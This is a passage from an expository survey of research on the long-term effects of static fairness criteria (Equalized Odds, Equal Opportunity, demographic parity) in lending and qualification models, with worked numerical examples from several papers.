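Demographic parity closes the gap in this model. If the gatekeeper accepts one sixth of each group, both groups gain the same amount from acceptance each round, while the leak halves the difference between their means. Both means converge to 5/3. The rule violates Equalized Odds at first, because the gatekeeper accepts every qualified member of the smaller group, along with some unqualified ones, but only 86% of the qualified members of the larger group in the first round. The cutoffs converge along with the means, and the rule ends up perfectly accurate again.

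In Liu, Wilson and colleagues' investment model, a perfectly accurate decision rule closes the gap between groups with equal costs. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, an equally accurate rule leads to the greatest inequality the model allows. The results differ only because the two models make different assumptions about how people become qualified. Paaßen and colleagues say that their model is not necessarily realistic and that they offer it to show that contexts with this outcome can exist.

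### Imitation in separate communities

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, looked for a counterexample in which groups differ only in where they start. In their model, a bank serves several isolated communities. Credit scores are equally informative in all of them, and people everywhere gain equally from a loan. The bank knows the overall qualification rate and chooses the single cutoff that maximizes its return. Because scores are equally informative, a common cutoff meets Equalized Odds. Raab and Liu also prove that if the bank sets a cutoff for each community, it meets Equalized Odds only when all the cutoffs are the same.

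People in this model don't know the bank's error rates, so they look at their neighbours to decide whether qualifying for a loan is worth the effort. If a friend built up a credit history, got a loan and now runs a small business, they have a reason to do the same. But if many neighbours got loans without being qualified and seem to be doing well, qualifying looks like a waste of effort.

Let W₁ be the average success of qualified people. It equals the true positive rate times their success when accepted, plus the remaining probability times their success when rejected. Let W₀ be the average success of unqualified people, which depends on the false positive rate in the same way. If a community's qualification rate is s, its rate in the next round is

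s′ = s × W₁ / (s × W₁ + (1 − s) × W₀).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing traits in a population. A strategy spreads faster when it is more successful and when more people already follow it, because others then see more examples of it.

The equation has a simple consequence for the gap. The unqualified share in the next round is 1 − s′ = (1 − s) × W₀ / (s × W₁ + (1 − s) × W₀). Dividing the first expression by the second removes the denominator:

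s′ / (1 − s′) = (W₁ / W₀) × s / (1 − s).

The odds of being qualified are s / (1 − s). Under Equalized Odds, W₁ and W₀ are the same in every community, so each round multiplies every community's odds by the same number. The ratio between two communities' odds therefore never changes.

If two communities have qualification rates of 0.6 and 0.3, their odds of being qualified are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If qualified people do 20% better than unqualified ones, the odds rise to 1.8 and 0.51 and the rates to 0.64 and 0.34. Both communities have improved, but the ratio is still 3.5. The derivation doesn't assume that the bank maximizes its return, so a more generous bank that kept to Equalized Odds would not reduce the ratio either.

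Raab and Liu measure the gap as the difference in rates. They prove that a gap never reaches zero in a finite number of rounds, and that some of it remains even in the limit if the rates approach an equilibrium at which qualified and unqualified people do equally well.

Their main simulation shows how such an equilibrium arises. An unqualified person who gets a loan has the highest success, 5.5, compared with 1 for a qualified borrower. When more people qualify, the bank lowers its cutoff and lends to more unqualified people. Others copy them, and the qualification rate falls back. When fewer people qualify, the bank raises its cutoff and the process reverses. With two communities of equal size, the overall qualification rate settles at about 43%. Communities that start at 60% and 30% settle at about 58% and 28%, with the bank accepting 83% of qualified people and 15% of unqualified people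 in each.

Any other pair of rates that averages 43% would also be an equilibrium, including 43% in both communities, but nothing moves the communities towards equal rates. Raab and Liu considered easing the common cutoff slightly and temporarily, which acts as a subsidy for everyone. This can narrow the gap while it lasts, but both communities drift back once it ends.

The gap does vanish if qualifying always has a higher payoff than not qualifying, so that everyone eventually qualifies, or always has a lower one, so that nobody does. The odds ratio stays at 3.5, but when 99.9% of one community is qualified, so is 99.7% of the other. The bank then achieves long-term fairness under Equalized Odds, but only because the payoffs push every community to the same extreme.

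### Closing the gap by violating Equalized Odds

To change the odds ratio, the bank has to treat the communities differently. Raab and Liu designed a feedback controller, a rule that measures the current gap each round and adjusts the cutoffs in response. For two communities with population shares m₁ and m₂ and qualification rates s₁ and s₂, the adjustments are

first community: −ε × (s₁ − s₂) × m₂ / (s₁(1 − s₁))

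second community: +ε × (s₁ − s₂) × m₁ / (s₂(1 − s₂))

where ε sets the strength of the intervention. Near the stable equilibrium these adjustments leave the overall qualification rate unchanged and shrink the gap. In the simulation the communities converge to equal rates. The adjustments are proportional to the gap, so they fade as it closes, and the bank ends up meeting Equalized Odds again.

Suppose the communities are the same size, with qualification rates of 0.58 and 0.28, and ε is 0.1. The bank lowers the cutoff by 0.06 for the community that is ahead and raises it by 0.07 for the one behind. At this equilibrium, a stricter cutoff makes qualifying more worthwhile, because it mostly excludes unqualified borrowers whom others would have imitated. The controller therefore closes the gap by making loans harder to get in the worse-off community. Raab and Liu note that the bank could also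 lower the cutoff for everyone, so that nobody whom the common cutoff would have accepted is refused.

They also simulated two simpler policies. If the bank chooses the most profitable cutoff for each community separately, both communities converge to 43% and the gap closes. This policy violates both Equalized Odds and demographic parity. Under demographic parity, the gap remains. The bank has to lend to many unqualified people in the less qualified community, so people there have little reason to qualify. Coate and Loury called this a patronizing equilibrium. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, by contrast, demographic parity closes the gap.

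### Why no static criterion is enough

The two models use very different response rules. A more general argument shows that switching to another static criterion wouldn't help.

Suppose the lender with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 operates in three towns, and in each town 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. In the first town, people follow the investment rule with equal costs, and both groups' qualification rates are 0.6 in the next round. In the second, people imitate members of their own group, and the ratio between the two groups' odds of being qualified stays at 3.5. In the third, loans have no effect on anyone's later qualification, and the rates stay at 0.6 and 0.3. An auditor who sees only labels, groups and decisions would record identical figures in all three towns during the first round, so any criterion applied to those figures would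 give the same verdict in each. Since the gap closes only in the first town, passing the test can't guarantee that it will close.

The third town shows that a static criterion cannot guarantee that a gap will close if a lender can meet the criterion while the gap exists. There, the lender can repeat the same decisions indefinitely, meeting the criterion every time, and the gap never changes. This applies to demographic parity as much as to Equalized Odds. A lender could accept half of each group in every round while the qualification rates stayed at 0.6 and 0.3.

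A fairness criterion rules out a persistent qualification gap only if no lender can meet it while the gap exists. Meeting it therefore requires the gap to be closed, but the criterion gives the lender no way to close it. Requiring both Equalized Odds and demographic parity comes close to being such a criterion. By McNamara's identity, a lender can meet both only if the qualification gap is already zero or the lender's decisions carry no information about who is qualified.

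More data doesn't necessarily help the auditor. Hardt and colleagues built their two indistinguishable cases so that even the applicants' features could have the same joint distribution in both. The cases differ in the direction of causation. In the first, whether someone repays affects their record, while in the second, wealth affects whether they repay. A grant that raised the measured feature would therefore improve repayment only in the second case, where that feature is wealth.

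Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, extend the argument from error rates to criteria that require similar predictions for similar people and criteria that restrict how group membership may causally affect a prediction. All of these criteria describe the situation after the predictor is trained but before anyone uses it. The inequalities that matter arise later, from what people do with the predictions. Zezulka and Genin conclude that the criteria are "not probative" of whether an algorithm will worsen those inequalities.

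Zezulka and Genin tested whether this matters in practice, using the records of roughly 100,000 unemployed people in Switzerland from 2003. In these records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. They simulated an employment service that uses predicted risk to decide who gets places on training and other programmes. Requiring the predictions to satisfy demographic parity or Equal Opportunity made the programmes less effective, both at reducing long-term unemployment and at narrowing the gap between women and men. They did not test Equalized Odds, and they don't claim that constraints on predictions always make things worse. They recommend forecasting a policy's effect on the gap before adopting it.

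Counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, did little better in a simulation in *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. The simulation started from the 2003 credit scores. The gap between groups narrowed for about twelve rounds and then began to widen, even though the lender retrained its rule every round to meet the criterion.

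A defender of Equalized Odds could accept all this and still make the more interesting claim that equal error rates close gaps when people respond to decisions in some realistic way. Nobody expects a lending rule to close a gap in a town where loans change nothing. The two counterexamples bear on the defender's claim only if their response rules are plausible, and each has an obvious weak point.

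### Is success rationed by construction?

In Paaßen and colleagues' model, the 50 top-ranked people succeed in every round, so one group can improve only at the expense of the other. This suits competition for promotions better than it suits lending, where one borrower's repayment doesn't prevent another's. The model might seem to produce inequality only because it limits how many people can succeed.

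But the gap survives without rationing. Suppose the update equation, leak and gain stay the same, but anyone with a score above 3 succeeds and the gatekeeper has room for all of them. The gatekeeper still makes no mistakes, so it still meets Equalized Odds. Each group now develops independently of the other. A group whose mean is above about 1.68 gains more from acceptance than it loses through the leak, and its mean climbs to 6.1, at which 61% of its members are qualified. If a group's mean starts below 1.68, it falls to zero. The two groups start on either side of 1.68, with means of 1.5 and 2, so they end up further apart than they did with only 50 places.

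However, the result now depends much more on the starting point. If both groups begin above 1.68, they converge, and if both begin below it, they decline together. In the original example, where the number of places was fixed, even a slight lead was enough for the gap to persist or grow.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model without rationing, where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. Each person has a hidden socio-economic status, or "tier", between 0 and 1, which is also their probability of repaying a loan. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly those who would repay. The tiers of those accepted rise by a fixed percentage, and everyone else's fall by the same percentage. Suppose the change is 20%, and everyone starts with a tier of 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. In the first group, 60% of people rise to 0.72 and 40% fall to 0.48, so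 the average becomes 0.624. In the second, 30% rise to 0.36 and 70% fall to 0.24, so the average becomes 0.276. The gap grows from 0.30 to about 0.35 in one round.

Under some further assumptions about how tiers are distributed, Tang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor always widens the gap in the next round. They measure the gap as the average difference between the tiers a person would have in the two groups. The gap also widened over 20 rounds in both of their simulations. The proof depends on the assumptions, because if the tiers in the example were 0.3 and 0.1, the difference between the averages would shrink slightly. Both groups' tiers would fall, and the better-off group's would fall further because it starts higher.

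So a gap can grow without rationing. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) argues that rationing isn't sufficient for a gap to grow either. It models a college that has places for less than half of the population and can tell whether each person is a high or low type. If there are too few places for all the high types, each group gets places in proportion to its number of high types. Suppose there are 45 places and two groups of 100 people, one with 60 high types and the other with 30. The groups get 30 and 15 places, so half of the high types in each group get in and no low types do, which satisfies Equalized Odds. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that puts high types first, meets Equalized Odds and fills every place.

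Going to college makes people much more likely to be high types afterwards, and the population then reproduces to form the next generation. If the two groups benefit equally, gaps vanish on average in the long run. They can take a long time to close when college makes a large difference to people's prospects. Chance also keeps opening new gaps, especially in small populations, so the groups never settle at exact equality.

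Pokharel and colleagues then added a slight advantage for members of whichever group is ahead, such as better contacts or more visible role models. With this change, two groups that start out exactly equal drift apart by chance and one stays ahead permanently, even though the college meets Equalized Odds throughout.

This points to a better explanation than rationing for Paaßen and colleagues' result. In their equation, an acceptance raises the mean of the whole group, and everyone's next score is drawn from that mean, so people benefit when others in their group succeed. The real strength of such benefits has to be measured, but Pokharel and colleagues' model suggests that they needn't be large to make a gap permanent.

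### Are the groups sealed off from each other?

Raab and Liu's result depends on people imitating only members of their own group. They call this the most tenuous assumption of their model and conjecture that even fairly weak exchange between groups would lead to long-term fairness under the common cutoff.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose two communities of equal size are at the equilibrium, and in each round 1% of the people in each community copy a randomly chosen member of the other. The overall qualification rate doesn't change, so the bank has no reason to move its cutoff. But the higher of the two communities' rates falls by 1% of the gap between them, and the lower rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by 2% per round. Nothing in the model counteracts this, so the gap eventually disappears.

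The gap closes slowly, though. If it shrinks by 2% per round, it takes 34 rounds to halve, or 170 years if each round is a five-year loan. A bank that kept to Equalized Odds would eventually achieve long-term fairness, but few people now living in the worse-off community would notice the gap shrinking.

The assumption also affects which groups the counterexample covers. Laws and audits usually concern race or sex, and Raab and Liu warn that such categories may not match the boundaries across which people stop learning from each other. Men and women, for example, generally live in the same households. The counterexample better fits isolated towns or racial groups in a heavily segregated city.

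A gap doesn't always last, even when groups are sealed off from each other. Raab and Liu also simulated the same bank with people in every group having the same fixed probabilities of becoming or remaining qualified after each decision, and found that the gap could not persist. Imitation can sustain a gap because people in a highly qualified community have more good examples to follow, even when the bank treats everyone alike.

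## One round of lending: when equal true positive rates help or harm

Much of the worry that fairness criteria can backfire comes from a lending model by Liu and colleagues. They tested demographic parity and Equal Opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, but not Equalized Odds.

The model covers a single round and measures a group's progress by its average credit score. Liu and colleagues chose one round because the designer of a lending system usually knows when someone will next review it. They add that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions.

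### The outcome curve

Let ρ be the probability that an applicant repays, which rises with their credit score. If repayment adds 75 points to the score and default removes 150, the expected change from a loan is

75 × ρ − 150 × (1 − ρ) = 225 × ρ − 150.

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. Rejected applicants keep the same score on average.

The bank does a different calculation. Suppose a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan. Counting the earnings on a repaid loan as 1, its expected profit is

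ρ − 4 × (1 − ρ) = 5 × ρ − 4,

which is positive only if ρ is above 0.8. People whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 0.8 would therefore gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them. A fairness constraint helps a group if it gets the bank to lend to these people. It does damage if it pushes the bank much further down the scale.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 20 have a 0.75 chance, 50 have a 0.5 chance, and 10 are certain to default. The bank accepts people in order of score, highest first.

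| Share of group accepted | Repayment chance of the last people accepted | Their expected score change | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.75 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 90% | 0.5 | −37.5 | −4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −150 | −19.5 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. Here it peaks at an acceptance rate of 40% and falls below zero at 78%. It can't turn upwards again after the peak, because each additional borrower is less likely to repay than the one before.

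Without a constraint, the bank accepts only the top 20%, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. The average rises more than this at acceptance rates between 20% and 50%, rises less between 50% and 78% (relative harm), and falls above 78% (active harm).

Liu and colleagues proved that the unconstrained policy never does active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. They consider this a mild assumption, since a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays. The assumption could fail for a lender that charges very high interest. If a lender lost only half as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it would lend to anyone with more than a one-third chance of repaying. Without any constraint, it would then accept 90% of the group in the example, and the group's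 average score would fall by 4.5 points.

### Why group size matters

In a second, better-off group, 80% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 20% are certain to default. An unconstrained bank accepts the 80%, so its true positive rate in this group is 100%. In the disadvantaged group, 58 people would repay and the bank accepts 18 of them, a true positive rate of 31%. To satisfy Equal Opportunity, the bank has to lend more to the disadvantaged group, less to the better-off group, or both.

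If both groups have 100 members, the bank raises its acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group to 40%, the peak of the outcome curve, and cuts lending to the better-off group until both true positive rates are 57%. Also lending to the 50 people in the disadvantaged group with a 0.5 chance of repaying would lose the bank 75, while it would earn only about 17 more from the better-off group.

If the better-off group has 900 members, the same step earns about 155, so the bank will now take a loss on the disadvantaged group to keep lending to everyone creditworthy in the larger one. It accepts 90% of the disadvantaged group, whose average score falls.

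Liu and colleagues proved general versions of both results. Under some conditions on the score distributions, Equal Opportunity raises the disadvantaged group's average score more than the unconstrained policy would, provided the group's share of the population falls within a certain range. Under certain conditions, it does active harm whenever that share is small enough. The average stays the same if the bank stops lending exactly where the outcome curve crosses zero.

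With 900 people in the better-off group, the most profitable rule under each criterion has these effects:

| Rule | Disadvantaged group accepted | Its average score change | Better-off group's change | Change in the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | +10.5 | +42 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −0.75 | +42 | +42.75 |
| Equal Opportunity | 90% | −4.5 | +42 | +46.5 |
| Equalized Odds | 40% | +14.25 | +23.7 | +9.5 |

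The score gap widens under every rule, and it widens most under Equal Opportunity. Equalized Odds has a different effect because it also requires equal false positive rates. Under Equal Opportunity, the bank lends to 76% of the people who would default in the disadvantaged group, compared with 29% in the larger, better-off group. To meet Equalized Odds at the same true positive rate, the bank would have to lend to 76% of would-be defaulters in both groups, which would cost far too much. The bank does best with a true positive rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 17% in both groups. This is the best possible result for the disadvantaged group, but the better-off group loses nearly half of its gain.

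Equal false positive rates don't always prevent too much lending, though. Suppose instead that everyone in the larger group has a 0.9 chance of repaying. The bank then can't use scores in that group to predict who will default, so its true and false positive rates there are always equal. Equalized Odds requires them to be equal in the disadvantaged group too, and the most profitable way to achieve this is to accept everyone. This lowers the disadvantaged group's average score by 19.5 points, so Equalized Odds can do harm in a single round.

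Whether Equal Opportunity or demographic parity does better also depends on the population. Liu and colleagues found cases where each policy does harm while the other brings improvement, but they found Equal Opportunity safer in one common situation. Suppose the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would raise that average. Then, for some relative sizes of the two groups, demographic parity does active harm while Equal Opportunity brings improvement.

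### When Equal Opportunity means fewer loans

Equal Opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group. Suppose each group has 100 members and the bank still lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. In the disadvantaged group, 60 people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 40 are certain to default. In the other group, 70 people have a 0.9 chance and 30 have a 0.7 chance.

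The second group is better off, and an unconstrained bank lends to 70 of its members and 60 members of the disadvantaged group. But the true positive rate is higher in the disadvantaged group, where all 54 people who would repay get a loan. In the better-off group, 63 of the 84 people who would repay get one, or 75%.

The bank can equalize the rates by lending to the other 30 people in the better-off group, which would cost it 15. It's cheaper to equalize them by turning away 15 of the 60 creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged group, which costs 7.5. That group's average score then rises by 23.6 points instead of 31.5.

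This is relative harm, and Liu and colleagues trace it to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Its members are either good risks or very bad ones, so a cautious bank rarely rejects those who would have repaid. Demographic parity can't have this effect if the unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged group.

This result counts against the view that unequal true positive rates are a sign of mistreatment. Under natural assumptions, Liu and colleagues do expect a gap between groups to grow if the bank wrongly rejects a larger share of one group's creditworthy members, because those people miss the chance to raise their scores. But in this example, the bank makes that mistake more often in the better-off group, and equalizing the rates takes loans away from the worse-off group.

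### What the credit-score simulation found

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, setting their population shares at 18% and 82%. They took from the data the distribution of scores in each group, from 300 to 850, and the default rate at each score. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They let the chance of repaying at a given score differ by race, as it does in the data.

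The simulation used two versions of the bank. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend too much, and the average score of black borrowers fell. Equal Opportunity changed their average by about as much as the unconstrained policy, and neither did active harm. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, none of the three policies did active harm. This second bank breaks even only at a repayment chance of about 91%, so it turns away many more people who would gain from a loan, and a constraint that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help.

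The simulation therefore contains no case in which Equal Opportunity lowers a group's average score. The theorems show that this can happen in some populations, but not how common those populations are. Researchers who cite this work as evidence that static criteria cause harm have a stronger case with demographic parity, though it causes harm in only one of the simulation's two versions.

The data don't show how a loan changed anyone's score. Liu and colleagues assumed the gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and both of the bank's loss ratios, and they describe the resulting score changes as "simulated" in a shorter version of the paper. They also used defaults on existing accounts to estimate how likely people were to default on a new loan. Readers can try other values with the code in Liu's *delayedimpact* repository.

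The assumption that rejection has no effect is especially important. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for simulating such feedback, points out that rejected applicants may apply elsewhere and lose points with each credit check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this effect but consider it smaller than that of a default.

A large effect could reverse their conclusion about which policy is harmful. Suppose each rejection in the first example lowered a person's score by 50 points. The unconstrained bank rejects 80 of the 100 people in the disadvantaged group, so the average change would be 10.5 − 40 = −29.5 points. Equal Opportunity accepts 90 of them, so the average change would be −4.5 − 5 = −9.5 points. It would still lower the group's average score, but by much less than having no constraint. A credit check alone is unlikely to lower scores this much, but losing access to credit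 could harm people in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also found that both constraints help in more cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores.

### When a fairer rule also benefits the bank

So far, the bank has treated a constraint as a cost. But if a loan makes someone a better customer, the bank may benefit later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, examines when this happens. They consider a decision maker who chooses a rule by minimizing

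(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness

on the data it already has. The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the decision maker's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness does. The rule then changes people's scores, and the decision maker applies it again to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a rule with a higher fairness weight can do at least as well in this second application on both loss and unfairness, and strictly better on one of them.

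They frame this as a problem in performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that Liu and colleagues' lending model also fits the framework.

The answer depends partly on how one measures unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues use two measures. The first is the gap between the two groups' losses from rejection, which a decision maker can narrow by rejecting more people in the advantaged group. The second, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the loss of whichever group is worse off. With this measure, a higher fairness weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Either measure can count all rejections or only rejections of people who would have repaid. The gap measure is a variant of Equal Opportunity when it counts only people who would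 have repaid. None of these versions restricts false positives, so the results don't cover Equalized Odds.

Their main theorem concerns disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point. Suppose these applicants end up, on average, in a state that costs the bank less if it accepts them than if it rejects them. If rejection also lowers people's scores no more than default does, then under the Rawlsian measure some fairer rule beats every rule whose fairness weight is below a certain level.

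For example, the bank with a break-even point of 0.8 makes no expected profit on a loan to someone with exactly that chance of repaying. Suppose repayment raises the person's chance of repaying the next loan to 0.85. The bank's expected profit on that next loan is 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25. If the person defaults, their score falls and the bank rejects them next time, so it loses nothing further. Since the chance of repayment is 0.8, the first loan adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the bank's expected profit in the next round. If the bank had rejected the applicant, they would still be at the break-even point, and a loan to them in the next round would bring no expected profit. By the same reasoning, the bank gains in the next round from lending to people slightly below 0.8, which a fairness constraint can lead it to do.

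The comparison counts only the bank's loss in the second round and leaves out its loss on the extra loans in the first. This matters little if the extra borrowers are very close to the break-even point, because the bank loses almost nothing on them. But if a rule lowers the cutoff a long way, the later gain may not make up for the initial loss.

In their own simulation with the 2003 scores, Valdrighi and colleagues drew 500,000 applicants, 12% of them black and 88% white. A default cost the bank five times what it earned on a repaid loan and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. They used the Rawlsian measure and counted all rejections, so the simulation doesn't test the variant of Equal Opportunity. They varied how much repayment raised the score:

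| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer rule beats | Cutoff for black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With a fairness weight of zero, the cutoff for black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases. The more a repaid loan improved a borrower's score, the further the bank could lower the cutoff for black applicants before they stopped benefiting as a group.

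The result was different when they measured the gap between groups. The bank then also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because white applicants are the majority, the bank lost more on them than it gained on black applicants, and its loss in the second application was lowest with no weight on fairness. So a bank that equalizes groups partly by rejecting more people in the larger group can't count on recovering the cost.

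### Gains that come from falling qualification

A decision maker can benefit without borrowers being better off. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with a decision maker who cares about accuracy, and so counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error, just like accepting someone who defaults. They assume that default lowers a person's score by 150 points, while repayment and rejection leave it unchanged, so nobody's score can rise.

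Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying. If the bank rejects them in both rounds, it has a 0.5 chance of being wrong in the second. Now suppose it accepts them in the first round, and a default would reduce their chance of repaying to 0.2. Half the time they repay, and the chance of an error in the second round is still 0.5. The other half of the time they default, the bank rejects them in the second round, and the chance of an error is 0.2. The average chance of an error is therefore 0.35, so the bank's second-round decisions are more accurate, but only because borrowers who default become easier to classify.

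In the simulation, too, the bank accepted more black applicants who were likely to default as the fairness weight increased, and the average chance of repaying among black applicants fell. Even so, the bank's decisions were more accurate under fairer rules than under rules with small fairness weights. But when Valdrighi and colleagues measured the bank's loss by its returns on the loans it made, no fairer rule did better for the bank than the unconstrained one.

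Measures of fairness can improve for a similarly bad reason. Suppose a hospital decides whom to treat. Ineffective treatment does no harm, but untreated patients deteriorate until they can no longer benefit from treatment. If unfairness is the share of a group that would benefit from treatment but doesn't get it, the hospital can reduce that share in the next round by turning more patients away now, because those patients will no longer count as wrongly rejected.

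## Repeated rounds: when constraints narrow or widen the gap

Each year's loans change the population a lender faces next, so a single round can't show where two groups end up. Zhang and colleagues modelled repeated rounds of lending, tracking qualification rates rather than average credit scores. They analysed Equal Opportunity and demographic parity, not Equalized Odds, but the effects of Equalized Odds can also be derived from their equations.

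### Four transition probabilities

Everyone in the model is either qualified or unqualified in a given round, and the lender can't see which. It sees each applicant's group and a feature, such as a credit score, that tends to be higher among qualified people. It uses these to calculate the applicant's chance of being qualified. It then chooses cutoffs to maximize only its current round's profit, subject to any fairness constraint.

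After the decision, people may change. Four probabilities for each group, called transitions, describe how likely a person is to be qualified in the next round. For example:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Qualified now | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In this example, acceptance triples an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified and makes a qualified person more likely to stay qualified. Acceptance could instead lower these chances if people stop making an effort once they are accepted. Zhang and colleagues use the four transition probabilities to represent the combined effect of effort, cost, community support and anything else that matters, without modeling people's reasoning. These probabilities can differ between groups.

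### Equalized Odds with common transitions

The calculations in this part apply the model's equation to Equalized Odds. Suppose the lender has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and the transitions in the table hold for both. A qualified person then stays qualified with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84,

and an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability

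0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

If q is a group's qualification rate, its rate in the next round is

0.84 × q + 0.14 × (1 − q) = 0.14 + 0.70 × q.

The 0.14 cancels in the difference between the two groups' rates, so each round multiplies the gap by 0.70. Groups that start at 0.6 and 0.3 move to 0.56 and 0.35, then to 0.53 and 0.39. After ten rounds the gap is less than one percentage point. Both groups approach 0.467, the solution of q = 0.14 + 0.70 × q.

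As long as the two groups' error rates match in each round, the gap shrinks by at least a fifth per round, even if the lender changes those rates between rounds. With these transitions, the chance of staying qualified is never above 0.9 and the chance of becoming qualified is never below 0.1, so the factor multiplying the gap can't exceed 0.8. The same argument shows that the gap shrinks for any transition probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that both groups share, which is the range Zhang and colleagues consider. If unqualified people are more likely to be qualified next time than qualified people are, the factor is negative and the groups swap places each round, but the gap still shrinks.

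This is the closest thing to a guarantee that Equalized Odds has in any model where past qualification has a lasting effect. However, it depends little on the quality of the decisions. The gap closes over time because some qualified people become unqualified and some unqualified people become qualified, at the same rates in both groups. A lender who rejected everyone would halve the gap each round, with both groups approaching a qualification rate of 0.2. A lender who never made a mistake would reduce it by only 20% per round, with both approaching 0.5. Accurate decisions slow the process because they give the benefit of acceptance only to people who are already qualified.

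The gap is permanent if unqualified people never become qualified and qualified people always stay so, because the factor is then 1. If only a few people switch in each round, the gap closes very slowly. The result also depends on the transitions staying fixed when a group's qualification rate changes. A conference reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that people in the model can't observe and react to a policy's effect on their whole group. People in Raab and Liu's model do react this way, through imitation, which is why a gap can survive there.

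An unconstrained lender that rejects everyone in a group with few qualified members can keep that group behind indefinitely, even when the groups differ only in their history, much as in Coate and Loury's model. Equalized Odds closes this gap, although applying the same rule to both groups may again bring the group that is ahead down instead of bringing the other up.

### When only true positive rates match

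Equal Opportunity does not offer the same guarantee. With the same common transitions and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rate could be 0.2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. An unqualified person in the second group would then become qualified with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, compared with 0.14 in the first. The qualification rate would settle at 0.556 in the second group and 0.467 in the first.

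In this model, the group with more false positives ends up ahead, because acceptance helps unqualified people too. In the investment model, the same error rates put that group behind, because false positives weaken the incentive to qualify. Unequal false positive rates can therefore create a gap between identical groups in both models, but which group benefits depends on the model.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general result for cases like this, in which both groups have the same transitions, acceptance helps everyone, and qualified people have the same distribution of features in both groups. Unqualified people, however, tend to have lower features in one group than in the other, perhaps because a test is biased against them. The lender therefore identifies them more easily and gives fewer of them the mistaken loans that would have helped them. If the lender gains enough from a good loan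 relative to its loss on a bad one, Equal Opportunity always leaves a smaller gap than no constraint does, and the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it.

They checked this with nine randomly generated sets of parameters. Equal Opportunity removed between about 10% and 70% of the gap. Demographic parity left a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points in every case, and in five of them the previously disadvantaged group ended up slightly ahead. By the calculation above, exact Equalized Odds would remove the whole gap in all nine cases, since the transitions are the same for both groups. To achieve this, the lender would have to ignore some of what it knows about the group whose unqualified members are easier to spot.

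### Groups with different transitions

The position changes if one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. Suppose its four probabilities are 0.05 (unqualified, rejected), 0.2 (unqualified, accepted), 0.5 (qualified, rejected) and 0.8 (qualified, accepted), while the other group's are those in the table. With the same error rates as before, a qualified member of the worse-off group stays qualified with probability 0.74, and an unqualified one becomes qualified with probability 0.08. The group settles at

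0.08 / (0.08 + 0.26) = 0.235,

while the other still settles at 0.467. The gap of 0.23 is permanent. It would appear even if the two groups started out equal.

Choosing different error rates doesn't close the gap. All four of the worse-off group's probabilities are lower than the other group's, so under any common pair of error rates its members are less likely both to become qualified and to stay qualified. Rejecting everyone would reduce the gap to 0.11, but only because the groups' qualification rates would fall to 0.20 and 0.09.

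Equalized Odds could still leave a smaller gap than the unconstrained policy would. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem determines whether it does when features have the same distribution in both groups and only the transitions differ. In their example of university admission tests, equally qualified applicants may get similar scores whatever their background, but richer ones can afford to do more to improve after a rejection.

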